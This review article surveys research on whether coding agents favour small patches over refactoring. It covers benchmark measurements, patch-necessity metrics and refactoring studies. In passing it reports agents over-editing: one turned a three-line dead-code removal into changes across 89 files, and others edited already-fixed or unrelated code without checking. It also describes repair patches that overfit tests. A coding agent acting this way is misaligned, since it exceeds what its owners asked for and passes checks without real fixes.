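# Minimal-diff bias in coding agents and its possible sources in benchmarks, rewards and human commits

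## What is minimal-diff bias, and when is a small patch the wrong one?

Minimal-diff bias is a tendency to make small, local changes to a program even when reorganising the code would be better for the project. Critics often attribute it to coding agents, which are language models that use tools to edit software repositories. The usual explanation is that the benchmarks, training rewards, code reviewers and human examples that shape these models all favour small changes.

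Most of the work discussed here starts with an issue, which is a bug report or a feature request. A programmer answers it with a patch, or diff, which is the set of lines that a change adds and removes. A commit records a patch in the project's history, and a pull request proposes that the project's maintainers merge one or more commits after review. Refactoring, or structural change, reorganises code and, if it goes right, doesn't change what the code does. It is often mixed with other work, and *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this mixture tangled refactoring. The paper also cites an older distinction between root-canal refactoring, done on its own, and floss refactoring, done in passing while changing something else.

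Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI consist of a model and a harness, the program that supplies the model's prompt, tools and limits. The agent reads files, runs commands, makes edits and submits a patch. The model first learned to predict text, much of it public code, and its developers then trained it further. Fine-tuning on examples makes the model more likely to produce similar outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

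### Short, local, minimal, non-structural

Suppose a library reads three file formats, and each reader has its own slightly different copy of a routine that splits a line into fields. A user files an issue because the first reader crashes on an empty line. One patch adds a 4-line guard to that reader's copy so that it returns an empty result instead of crashing. Another patch changes 40 lines in 4 files to replace all three copies with a shared function that handles empty lines. An option between these two is to paste the guard into every copy.

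| Patch | Lines | Files | What could go while a test of the first reader still passes | Reorganises code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard in the first reader | 4 | 1 | Nothing | No |
| Guard in every reader | 12 | 3 | Two of the guards | No |
| Shared function | 40 | 4 | The edits to the second and third readers | Yes |

People who call the first patch "minimal" may mean that it is short, that it touches few places, that it contains nothing unnecessary, or that it leaves the code's structure unchanged. These properties are easy to confuse because the guard has all four, but other patches have only some of them.

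A short patch is not always a local one. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance problems that agents fixed, found that agents spread a single fix over several files more often than developers in an earlier sample had, with a small edit in each file. Some bugs can only be fixed by changing several separate places in the code, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested four agents on 372 of them. A strong preference for local edits would probably make an agent's fixes to such bugs less often correct, as well as less tidy.

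Minimality is the hardest of the four to define. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) distinguishes three versions. A global minimum has the fewest edits of any patch that passes some acceptance check, but finding it requires searching exponentially many combinations of edits. A semantic minimum is the smallest change in meaning that satisfies a specification, but projects rarely have one. The third version, 1-minimality, is the one researchers can use in practice. A patch is 1-minimal if removing any single block of edits makes the check fail. Verifying this takes one run of the check per block, although two blocks that each look necessary might still be removable together.

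Goel and colleagues use this to define a score, the number of needed blocks divided by the total number of blocks, which equals 1 exactly when the patch is 1-minimal. In their example, a date parser raises an error on empty input when it should return nothing. An imaginary agent submits four blocks: a type check, the fix, a renamed variable and a line of debug logging. The fix is the only block whose removal makes the test fail, so the patch scores 1/4.

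"Needed" here means needed to pass the tests, but the project may need edits that the tests don't. When Goel and colleagues graded developers' own patches this way, they found a third of the code blocks unneeded. Yet 84% of the blocks they then probed with further inputs did change the program's behaviour. In the table above, the edits to the second and third readers likewise look superfluous only because the test exercises just the first.

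The size of a patch does not show whether it changes the code's structure. Renaming a function with two callers is a refactoring that takes only three lines. Adding a 200-line reader for a fourth file format, with another copy of the line-splitting routine pasted in, makes a large patch with no refactoring. So the tendency of agents' patches to be larger than developers' does not show whether agents avoid structural change.

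### When a maintainer would want each patch

Which patch a maintainer would want for the library depends on facts that the issue may not mention. If a release is due tomorrow, the guard is the obvious choice, because it takes a minute to review and doesn't change the other two readers. *Every bug report is now a patch-or-redesign decision* (2026), an essay by a developer who works with coding agents, lists several situations that favour a plain patch: another team owns the code, the project is in a stability freeze, reviewers have no time for anything bigger, nobody has yet suffered from the flaw that a redesign would remove, or there is no proper way to test the redesign. If the library's second and third readers have no tests, the 40-line patch would fix the known crash but might introduce new ones that go unnoticed.

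The shared function is the better choice when the duplication is the underlying defect. Empty lines may well crash the other two readers too, and if the project has spent years fixing each bug separately in every copy, the guard continues that pattern. The essay describes a comparable case. A tool collected message drafts from one section of a planning file and missed drafts in other sections. The narrow fix was to add another heading to the list the tool recognised. But a language-model workflow wrote those files and put drafts wherever they suited the narrative, so no list of headings would have stayed complete. The developer had the tool search the whole document instead.

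The essay argues more broadly that reading narrowly and changing little made sense when fixing a bug took hours of reading and minutes of typing. An agent can now read a whole subsystem in minutes, so the essay contends that the minimal patch persists mostly out of habit. This argument is persuasive about reading but less so about review, which the essay concedes still takes a lot of work. The example also comes from a project in which one person built the tool, used it and reported the bugs. Even there, two of the releases that followed a screen layout redesign fixed regressions in the new layout.

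The essay's own advice to ship a fix first and redesign in a separate series of changes complicates this. A maintainer who works that way would want the guard as the fix for the issue, even in a library that badly needs the shared function. An agent's mistake would then be never proposing the redesign, and nobody could see that mistake in the first patch.

Owners also complain of the opposite error, called over-editing, in which an agent changes more than the task needs. Tian and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to remove three lines of dead code and responded with 16,881 lines of structural changes across 89 files. In another project, the task was to raise a timeout in an unreliable test, and the agent added so much else that a developer asked it to "limit the changes to absolute minimum."

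Judging bias therefore requires a standard outside the patch, and the sensible one is what the project's owners would want. An agent has minimal-diff bias if, over many tasks, it adds the guard where the owners would want the shared function more often than it makes the opposite mistake. A small patch alone is not evidence of bias, because the owners may want a small patch.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, a 2026 conference paper, applies a standard of this kind to the simplest case, in which the code should not change at all. It tested five models, in four harnesses, on 200 tasks where any code edit, however short, was too much, such as stale reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. Agents proposed undesirable changes in 35 to 65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the problem first helped somewhat, but it also made them hold back on partly fixed problems that still needed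 a patch. Because reducing one error can increase the other, a fair test of bias has to count both unnecessary edits and missing ones.

### Small patches in program repair before language models

The preference for small patches is older than coding agents. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced the tool later known as GenProg. The tool starts with a program, a few tests that it passes and one that it fails. It randomly deletes statements, swaps them or inserts copies from elsewhere in the program, then builds new variants from those that pass more tests until one passes them all. This search can leave unnecessary edits that make the patch hard to inspect, so the tool then uses delta debugging to remove edits that aren't needed to pass the tests. The
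 result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining edit would make a test fail. Across ten C programs, this step cut the average repair from 53.7 lines to 4.

One of those repairs resembles the library example. The program flex, which generates text scanners, used the same code to copy text into a fixed-size buffer in seven places, and some of those copies took unterminated text from the user. The repair by Weimer and colleagues changed only one of the unsafe copies, but it passed the tests.

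Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury (2015), in *DirectFix*, made simplicity the goal of the search for a repair. They argued that maintainers accept small patches more readily, and hypothesised that simple repairs are less likely to disturb behaviour that was already correct. They illustrated the hypothesis with a loop that looks for a character in a string but stops one position early. Three tests search for a question mark or an exclamation mark. A repair that returns "found" whenever the character is one of those two passes every test but leaves the bug in place. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal" in the loop condition also passes every test, and it fixes the bug.

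DirectFix translates the program and its tests into a logical formula. A solver then looks for a version that passes the tests (a hard constraint) and keeps as many existing pieces of the program as possible (soft constraints). DirectFix found a repair for 59% of its subjects, and 56% of those repairs were equivalent to the true fix, more than three times the figure for an earlier tool, SemFix. It also broke less untested behaviour. This is decent evidence for the hypothesis but not a clean test of it, because DirectFix could change several lines at once and SemFix could not.

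A more direct test, also from 2015, counted against at least one form of the idea. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues ran repair tools on faulty versions of six small student programs, each with two independent sets of tests. The tools used one set, and the researchers held back the other. A patch that passes the first set but fails some of the second has overfitted to the tests instead of solving the task. The median patch passed only 75% of the held-back tests, both for GenProg and for TrpAutoRepair, which never makes more than one edit. The researchers also compared GenProg's patches before and after delta debugging and found no significant difference in how many tests the patches passed.

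Trimming a patch does not prevent overfitting. Delta debugging removes edits that don't affect the test results, but a special case written to pass those tests does affect them, so it stays. This finding does not refute DirectFix, which looks for the simplest repair from the start instead of trimming an existing one.

Small patches can be a sign of overfitting. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found that 104 of the 110 GenProg patches that actually produced correct outputs on the tests amounted to a single deletion of functionality. Earlier researchers had wondered why GenProg managed with simple patches where humans had written complex ones. Qi and colleagues answered that the humans wrote complex patches because the defects required them. They also built a tool that can only remove functionality,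 and it found correct patches for three defects, compared with two for GenProg. More recently, *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) examines how often coding agents remove a defect by deleting the feature that contains it.

### Where a bias could come from

If coding agents do lean towards the guard, the bias has four main possible sources. One is evaluation. Developers compare models on issue-resolution benchmarks, which give an agent a repository and an issue and use hidden tests to decide whether its patch counts as a solution. For the library, the guard and the shared function would both pass, but the shared function has more ways to fail. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that passing such tests reveals little about whether a patch respects a project's design constraints.

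A training reward that depends only on tests could have the same effect. Some rewards instead score how closely a patch's text matches the reference patch, which is the change the project's developers merged. Such a reward favours the guard only if the developers wrote one.

Imitation is the third possible source, since models learn from an enormous number of human commits. It is not obvious whether this makes patches smaller or larger. Tian and colleagues suggest that agents may inherit the habit of tangled refactoring from open-source history, where it is widespread. That habit would push agents towards more structural change.

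Finally, an agent may supply the guard because the harness's prompt or the user's request told it to make the smallest possible change. This explanation is the easiest to check, because if it is right, a different instruction should produce a different patch.

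## Are agents' patches smaller than developers' patches?

Some early evidence supports the claim that agents write too little. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the issue-resolution benchmark used in most later measurements. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 popular Python projects, and each is built from an issue and the merged pull request that resolved it. The tests in that pull request serve as the hidden tests. A patch must make the fail-to-pass tests pass without breaking the pass-to-pass tests.

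Jimenez and colleagues found that models wrote shorter patches than developers did. On the same tasks, five models' patches averaged between 16.7 and 30.1 lines, while the developers' reference patches averaged 39.1. These totals seem to include the unchanged lines that a diff prints around each edit, because they are much higher than the added and removed lines combined. Counting only added and removed lines, Claude 2 changed about 6 lines per task and the developers about 18. The paper also reports that models' patches were less than half as long as reference patches, at 30.1 lines against 74.5. That comparison exaggerates the gap because 30.1 is the average for ChatGPT-3.5 alone, while 74.5 covers every task in the benchmark, including those for which the model produced no usable patch.

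The early models wrote smaller patches than the developers did, but this doesn't reveal much about whether the models preferred small changes. The figures include every patch that applied cleanly to the code, right or wrong, and most were wrong. Claude 2 resolved under 5% of the tasks even when it received exactly the files that the developers had edited. A wrong patch may be short because the model missed part of the problem.

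The researchers also read 11 of the attempts closely. They described a "greedy" approach that tried to fix the stated problem directly with little regard for the surrounding code, whereas many reference patches made structural improvements that also prevented future issues. This is an early version of the claim that agents favor minimal diffs, but it is based on a few examples from models that could not run the code they were editing.

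### From single answers to agents

A year later, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reported the reverse, with the model adding more lines than the developers. The system gave models tools to search a repository, view files 100 lines at a time, replace a range of lines and run commands. With these tools, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.5% of the same benchmark, compared with 1.3% when it had to answer in one go. On the tasks it resolved, it added an average of 5.7 lines, compared with the developers' 3.6, excluding outliers. Over all tasks, it added an average of 16.6 lines, compared with the developers' 11.7.

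The reversal applies only to additions. GPT-4 Turbo still removed fewer lines than the developers did, 1.4 against 4.1 over all tasks.

The change in working conditions probably explains much of the growth in patch size. In the 2023 set-up, a model read the issue and some files, then had to write a patch in a strict format in a single response, without running anything. When an ordinary search tool chose the files, more than half of Claude 2's patches failed to apply. An agent typically writes a script that reproduces the bug, edits the code, reruns the script and edits again. The patch is the difference between the repository before and after the session, so it includes any script the agent forgot to delete. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the extra size to such reproduction code, so the fix itself may hardly have grown.

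### How much larger?

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 28 systems from the November 2025 leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for clear issues and fair tests. For each task a system resolved, the study divided the number of lines the system changed by the number changed in the developers' reference patch, and averaged these ratios. By this measure, all 28 systems changed more lines than the developers. The median system changed 121.78% more, or about 2.2 times as many.

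Leftover files account for the extreme cases. Four systems' patches were more than 1,000% larger than the developers', and each system had left tests or reproduction scripts in over three-quarters of its successful patches. But the median system left such files in only seven patches, and the five systems that left none still produced patches 18 to 98% larger than the developers'.

The result also depends on how patch sizes are averaged. Suppose the developers changed 2 lines for one task and 50 for another, and an agent changed 8 and 40. The ratios of agent to developer lines are 4 and 0.8, which average 2.4, so the agent's patches look 140% larger. But the agent changed fewer lines in total, 48 compared with the developers' 52. Many fixes in the benchmark are only a few lines long, and these strongly affect an average of ratios.

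Luo and colleagues also measured cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code, so it rises with every added condition. The median system's patches scored 43.99% higher than the developers'. This could mean agents tend to solve problems by adding special cases, like the guard in the library example. The result looks fragile, though, because conditions in leftover scripts also raise the score. Of the five systems that left no extra files, two scored above the developers and three below.

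Systems that repeatedly revised their candidate patches produced patches 406% larger than the developers', compared with 96% larger for systems that did not. The difference fits the edit-and-run loop explanation, but the effect is small by the standard measure, and Luo and colleagues treat it only as an association.

Goel and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer models and separated the kinds of edit. They analysed 7,660 successful attempts by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI agent, of which 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified. On that benchmark, most of the difference in size was in the tests:

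| Lines that count | Agent's lines per developer line, median model | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Whole patch | 2.33 | 0.94–5.10 |
| Everything outside test files | 1.09 | 0.79–2.03 |
| Code only | 0.86 | 0.72–1.36 |

The first row is not a like-for-like comparison because it uses whole patches, which include the agents' tests but not the developers'. The developers also wrote tests, since Jimenez and colleagues accepted only pull requests that changed test files, but the benchmark stores those tests separately from the reference patch.

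The tests that agents add are also useful for catching bugs. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had patched. The agents' new tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the hidden tests.

Counting only code, 14 of the 18 models changed fewer lines in total than the developers, although the median task showed no difference. The gap in the totals therefore probably comes from tasks where the developers wrote a lot, which are also the tasks where structural work seems most likely. This is better evidence of minimal-diff bias than the 2023 figures, because every patch here passed the hidden tests.

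Pull requests on GitHub usually include tests, whether an agent or a developer wrote them. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 31,268 agent pull requests with 6,135 human ones and found nearly the same median size, 90 changed lines against 88. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), an earlier study of pull requests made with Claude Code, found that the agent's pull requests added a median of 48 lines and the human ones 24. But 40% of the agent's pull requests in that sample served several purposes, compared with 12% of the human ones.

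Agents' pull requests seem somewhat more local. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, the median agent pull request touched three files in one directory, compared with four files in two directories for the median human one. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that people touched more files and deleted more code, with medium-sized effects, though the agents varied considerably. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people touched more files too, but the difference was negligible. None of these comparisons gave agents and people the same tasks. People may give agents narrower tasks, which would produce the same pattern without any bias in the agents.

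### Are the extra edits needed?

A large patch may consist entirely of useful edits, so Goel and colleagues tested the edits one by one. Their method has four steps:

1. **Replay the session.** The log of an agent's session, called its trajectory, records the agent's commands but not the state of the files after each one. The researchers repeat the edits on the original files and note which step last wrote each line. They discard the session if the result differs from the submitted patch, which happened in about 3% of cases on SWE-bench Verified.
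2. **Split the patch into units.** A unit is a continuous block of changed lines in one file, and a new file counts as one unit. The researchers label each unit as code, test, documentation, configuration or formatting.
3. **Revert one unit.** They undo that block and leave the rest of the patch in place.
4. **Rerun the hidden tests.** If a test now fails, the unit was needed. They then restore it and go on to the next.

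Let S be the repository with the full patch, and S ⊖ u the same repository with unit u undone. The function O equals 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. For a patch with k units, the score from the date-parser example, called necessity precision (NP), is then:

n(u) = 1 − O(S ⊖ u)

NP = [n(u₁) + n(u₂) + … + n(uₖ)] / k

For the main comparison, Goel and colleagues scored only code units, because the benchmark resets test files before grading, so it cannot show whether a test edit was needed.

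On SWE-bench Verified, the agents' patches were, if anything, slightly leaner than the developers' by this test, averaging 0.887 compared with 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and three (all versions of Gemini Flash) left more.

The developers' average of 0.864 is higher than the share of their code blocks needed to pass the tests, which was only two-thirds, because half of their patches contain a single code unit and a successful patch with one unit automatically scores 1. Among patches with several code units, the developers averaged 0.73 and the agents about 0.75.

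The replay also shows that only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code units came from steps in which the agent was exploring, reproducing the bug or testing a hypothesis. Steps that wrote the intended fix produced 83% of them. The forgotten scripts that made patches larger in 2024 have almost disappeared from these newer models' successful patches. The remaining unneeded code is harder to clean up because it is mixed into the fix.

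### Why the comparison flips under a stronger check

Because the hidden tests miss some needed behaviour, Goel and colleagues ran a second check on the code units they had classed as unneeded based on the tests. A language model wrote short programs that called the changed code. They ran these programs on three versions of the repository: with the agent's full patch, with the agent's patch but the unit undone, and with the developers' patch. If undoing the unit changed the results and the developers' version behaved like the full patch, they counted the unit as needed.

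Under this stronger oracle (a check that accepts or rejects a program), the developers' average rose to 0.970 and the agents' only to 0.925. The agents had led by 2.3 percentage points but now trailed by 4.5.

The flip occurs because the second check uses the developers' behaviour as the standard. It counted 84% of the developers' doubtful units as needed, but only 35% of the agents'. The check compares the developers' patch with itself, so any developer's unit that changes behaviour passes. An agent's unit passes only if the developers chose the same behaviour. Suppose an agent's guard in the library also returns an empty result for a line of spaces, but the developers' fix does not. The check would count that extra condition as unneeded, even if the maintainers would have welcomed it.

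Goel and colleagues also tried a neutral rule, under which a unit counts as needed if it changes behaviour in any way, and the agents led again, by 0.978 to 0.970. Which group scores higher therefore depends on how one treats behaviour that nobody tested and the developers did not write. About 45% of the agents' doubtful units were clearly of this kind, because the developers' version behaved as though the unit were absent. A human reviewer would have to judge whether each of these was a sensible precaution or an unwanted change, and none has yet done so.

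The other 932 attempts were on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks in five programming languages. Most of the tasks ask for new features, and patches have about six times as many units as on SWE-bench Verified. On DeepSWE, code made up 58% of the agents' extra edits (test edits plus everything the hidden tests did not need) and tests 26%, compared with 21% and 61% on SWE-bench Verified. Agents scored 0.797 and developers 0.785, both lower than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model did significantly better than the developers.

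On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, with a rank correlation of −0.59 between resolve rate and necessity precision. On SWE-bench Verified, there was almost no relation (−0.10). The DeepSWE result does not show that stronger models are wasteful, because tests for a large feature may leave more of its behaviour unchecked, and Goel and colleagues did not run the stronger check on these tasks.

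### When the right change is known

Tasks with a known minimal repair avoid some of this uncertainty. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, built such tasks by planting a small error in each of the correct solutions to 400 programming problems. Over-editing was widespread even among strong models such as GPT-5.5, and occurred alongside high rates of correct repairs. This is stronger evidence of over-editing than a comparison with developers' patches, although the tasks are much smaller than work on a whole repository.

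*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* introduces FixedBench, a benchmark of tasks that need no new code. The researchers built it from SWE-bench Verified by committing the reference patch before the agent started. Agents still made undesirable changes in 35 to 65% of cases, not counting edits to tests, comments or documentation. They could see the fix as the latest commit in the project's history and could run the tests without any set-up.

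The researchers then varied the instructions for two models. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model correctly left the code alone, with margins of error of roughly 4 to 7 points:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue text alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
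| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Reproducing the bug did not help by itself, and telling GPT-5.4 mini to do so made its results worse. Explicit permission to stop did help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was already fixed in about 80% of runs under both of the last two instructions, but it left the code alone much more often under the last one. More reasoning effort made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 mini.

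In 87% of the logged runs where Sonnet received only the issue text and made unnecessary edits, it changed something other than the reported bug. A blog post from ETH SRI, the Zurich research group behind the benchmark, describes a similar run by another model, GLM-5. The model found that an earlier commit had fixed the issue, then wrongly identified a bug in unrelated code and edited the code to fix it, without checking whether the edit had any effect.

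The researchers call this an action bias and suspect that it comes from training on tasks that always require a change. In a follow-up, they applied a faulty patch from a weaker model in each of 150 tasks, so the code still needed work. Given only the issue text, Sonnet left the code alone in 71% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. Adding the instruction that had worked best before raised these figures to 81% and 94%. Both models edited broken code less often than they had edited correct code. The 150 tasks were harder than average, which may partly explain this, but a general bias toward editing cannot fully explain the results. The agents also seem to be poor at telling a finished fix from an unfinished one.

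FixedBench does not show whether agents prefer small patches, because it counts a one-line edit and a whole-module rewrite each as one failure. An agent could easily have both faults, adding a guard where the code needs no change and adding one where the code needs a shared function.

### What line counts cannot show

The claim that current agents write too little is wrong for whole patches but still holds for code on larger jobs. Goel and colleagues ran a small additional comparison on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose reference patches are large. The two models they tested there wrote about 9 code units per task, while the developers wrote more than 12. Passing the hidden tests required only about half of the developers' code, so the agents could pass while leaving much of it out.

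The missing code might be refactoring, extra features, support for unusual inputs or plain excess, and a line count can't distinguish between them. Patches of equal length can also differ in whether they refactor. In the library example, an agent that adds the 4-line guard and a 36-line test produces a 40-line patch. This is as long as the patch that removes the duplication by introducing the shared function, but it leaves all three copies in place.

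Necessity precision measures only the edits that are present, so it does not fill this gap. If the hidden tests exercise just the first reader, the guard scores 1. The shared function, with one unit in each of its four files, scores 1/2, because the edits to the second and third readers could be removed without making any test fail. An agent that always chose the guard would therefore score well on this measure. To find out whether agents avoid structural work, researchers have to identify the refactorings in each patch and compare them with what the developers did for the same issue.

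## Do agents restructure less than developers while fixing issues?

Agents restructured code less often than developers did on the same 128 Java issues. Tian and colleagues took the issues from Multi-SWE-bench, which extends SWE-bench to more programming languages, and checked by hand that none was mainly a request for refactoring. Any refactoring in the patches therefore accompanied a bug fix or a feature.

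The benchmark's repository holds 4,608 agent patches for these issues, one for each combination of issue, harness and model. The harnesses were SWE-agent, OpenHands and Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps. The twelve models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers excluded a fifth of the patches because they were empty or did not apply to the code, and two more because an agent had rolled a whole project back to an earlier version. This left 3,691.

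They searched for refactorings with RefactoringMiner, which parses the code before and after a change into syntax trees, matches the corresponding statements and looks for about 100 known patterns. For example, if statements move from a method into a new method that the old one calls, it reports an Extract Method refactoring. It considers only the form of a change, and it had counted the two rollbacks as 1,122 refactorings.

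| | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with at least one refactoring | 21.43% | 36.72% |
| Refactorings per patch | 0.66 | 1.75 |
| Different types of refactoring, all patches together | 73 | 46 |
| Most common type | Extract Variable | Extract Method |

All twelve models refactored less often than the developers, from 11.46% of patches for Doubao-1.5-pro to 28.78% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers' figure comes from only 128 patches and has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the gap is clear for the average model but less certain for the models that refactored most. The harness also affected how often the same twelve models refactored, with refactoring in 25.85% of SWE-agent's patches and 14.68% of OpenHands' patches.

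Because the issues were the same, one can also ask whether agents refactored where the developers had:

| | Developers refactored | Developers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refactored | 398 patches | 393 patches |
| Agent did not | 942 patches | 1,958 patches |

Agents refactored in 30% of their patches for issues where the developers had refactored, and in 17% of their other patches. So something in the issue or the code did prompt them to restructure, but they still didn't refactor in most of the patches where developers had. If the developers' choice is a fair guide to what a project's owners want, agents left out a wanted refactoring 2.4 times as often as they added an unwanted one. We would expect this imbalance from minimal-diff bias, but the same agents also over-edited, in the 393 patches in the top right cell.

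### What kind of restructuring?

Extract Variable gives a name to an expression and changes nothing outside the method that contains it. Extract Method moves a block of code into its own method, which other code can then call. Replacing the three copies of the line-splitting routine with a shared function would be an Extract Method refactoring.

The developers used Extract Method in 18 of their 128 patches and Extract Variable in 11. For agents, Extract Variable was the most common refactoring across the models. This difference seems more informative than the overall rate, because an agent could tidy many expressions without removing any duplicate code.

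Agents used 73 types of refactoring and developers used 46, but this is weak evidence that agents refactor more inventively. The comparison covers 3,691 agent patches and only 128 developer patches, and a larger sample will turn up more rare types. Even with roughly 300 patches each, only two of the twelve models used more types than the developers. All 73 types appeared in patches from one harness, SWE-agent, while patches from Agentless and OpenHands covered 35 and 36.

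### Did the agents' refactorings do any good?

Tian and colleagues asked two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge whether each refactoring in the agents' patches was necessary for the fix and whether it was safe, meaning correctly carried out. DeepSeek judged 46% of the refactorings unnecessary and Gemini 58%. The models judged only about a third to be both necessary and safe.

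I would be wrong to read these figures as a measure of what maintainers want. 

The researchers instructed the judging models to minimise the scope of the change and to count a refactoring as necessary only if the fix could not work without it. By that definition the shared function is unnecessary, because the guard also stops the crash. The models never judged the developers' refactorings, many of which might have failed the same test. The researchers also did not check the verdicts against human judgement on a large scale.

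The safety problem is easier to confirm, because a compiler can detect part of it. Patches with refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling, after controlling for issue difficulty, the model, the harness, patch size and overlap with the reference patch. Their odds of passing the tests were about the same as those of other patches (odds ratio 1.09, not significantly different from 1). Refactorings that changed methods were associated with much lower odds of compiling (odds ratio 0.23) and of passing the tests (0.22), while those that removed something, such as an unused parameter, were associated with better results.

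One issue in the Java library jackson-databind shows how a method-level refactoring can go wrong. The developers left the existing method alone and added a new version with an extra parameter, and 22 agent patches succeeded by doing the same. Another agent added the parameter to the existing method, and the code no longer compiled because the class had to provide the method in its original form. For models that handled such changes this badly, leaving existing methods alone was often safer.

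Some changes that RefactoringMiner counted as refactoring were not. In a patch for the library gson, an agent overwrote the top of a source file with an unrelated test class, and RefactoringMiner recorded this as Move Class. Misclassified edits like this probably account for some of the link between refactoring and failed compilation.

Tian and colleagues then built RefUntangle, which uses the verdicts to revise a patch. A language model removes the refactorings judged unnecessary, repairs those judged necessary but unsafe, and keeps the rest. Among flagged patches that had not resolved their issue, the share that compiled rose from 19.34% to 38.33%, averaged over the two models, and 2.79% of the patches, including the gson patch, passed all the tests after revision. But the researchers compared the revised patches only with the originals. They had no control in which the same model revised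 the patch without information about the refactorings, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from a second attempt.

### Agents at work in real projects

Evidence from deployed agents is more recent and covers far more code, but it compares agents and people on different tasks. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that refactoring was a stated aim in 26.1% of 14,998 agent commits in Java projects. A commit counted if RefactoringMiner found a refactoring and the message matched a list of patterns. The true figure is probably lower, because the list includes words beginning with "add", "fix" and "chang", and a language model later judged 11.4% of the matching commits to be bug fixes.

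Even so, refactoring seems to be a common aim of agents' commits. This does not contradict the result on Multi-SWE-bench, where agents were not asked to refactor.

Horikawa and colleagues also sorted refactorings into three levels, according to whether they change a signature (the part of a class, method or field that other code sees, such as its name and parameters), the code inside, or both:

| Level | What changes | Examples | Agents | Humans |
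|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Signatures only | Move Class, Rename Method, Add Method Annotation | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Medium | Signatures and code inside | Extract Method | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Low | Code inside only | Extract Variable, Rename Variable | 27.6% | 24.4% |

These figures come from the revised version of the paper, and the differences are small. The first version reported low-level refactoring at 35.8% for agents and high-level at 43.0%, and concluded that agents preferred local edits. Later work, including Tian et al., still cites this conclusion. The revised gap of about three points supports it only weakly, especially since the human figures come from a separate study and Codex made 89.3% of the agent commits.

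The label "high-level" is also misleading when studying minimal-diff bias. Adding an annotation (a marker in code for other tools to read) to a method counts as high-level, while Extract Method, which reorganises a program far more, counts as medium. An agent could therefore score well on high-level refactoring by adding annotations.

Agents and developers differ more in their stated reasons for refactoring than in the levels of refactoring. Removing duplication motivated 1.1% of the agents' refactoring commits, compared with 13.7% for developers in an earlier study at Microsoft, and reuse motivated 4.6%, compared with 12.9%. Either motive would lead someone to write the shared function. However, a language model assigned the agents' motives from commit messages and pull request titles, and it put over half of them under "maintainability", a category broad enough that it may include some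 work on duplication.

A second Java study, *How do Agents Refactor* (Ottenhof, Penner and colleagues, 2026), found that the five most common agent refactorings were all edits to annotations, whereas the developers' top three included Move Class and Extract Method. This contrast looks much starker than the first study's, but the agents' ranking mostly reflects a few very large batches of annotation edits. Just 22 commits by Claude Code supplied 16,780 of the 36,196 agent refactorings, and over nine-tenths of those in the agents' top three types. Copilot's most common types were Remove Parameter and Move Class, which is much closer to the developers' list.

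In that study, Codex refactored about as often as developers did (in 17.29% of commits, compared with 17.66%), and Copilot somewhat less often (13.11%). The samples for Claude Code, Cursor and Devin were too small to conclude much. The developers' commits came from different projects than the agents' commits, none of them updated since January 2021, so differences between projects could easily produce or hide a gap of a few percentage points.

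A larger and newer study had similar results to the comparison on Multi-SWE-bench. *Evaluating Autonomous Coding Agents for Code Refactoring and Maintainability* (Joshi, 2026) analysed 321,986 pull requests in four languages and found that agents refactored less often than people and used fewer types of refactoring. When agents did refactor, they tended to affect larger regions of code, especially in less popular projects. This is consistent with agents seldom restructuring code but sometimes going much too far when they do.

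Newer models can produce tangled patches, which mix several purposes. In *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 131 such patches by a Claude Opus 4.6 agent and built a tool to split them into separate commits. They picked these patches because they were large and mixed, so the collection does not show how often the agent refactors.

### Other explanations for the gap

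Agents may refactor less for reasons other than a preference for small changes. The comparison on Multi-SWE-bench included every patch that applied, even those that failed the tests, and an agent that misunderstands an issue may never reach the code that needs restructuring. If this explained most of the gap, patches with refactoring should have passed the tests more often, but they did not pass significantly more often. But the statistical model controlled for patch size and overlap with the reference patch, which may have absorbed some of the effect. A refactoring rate for successful patches alone would settle the question, but Tian and colleagues do not report one.

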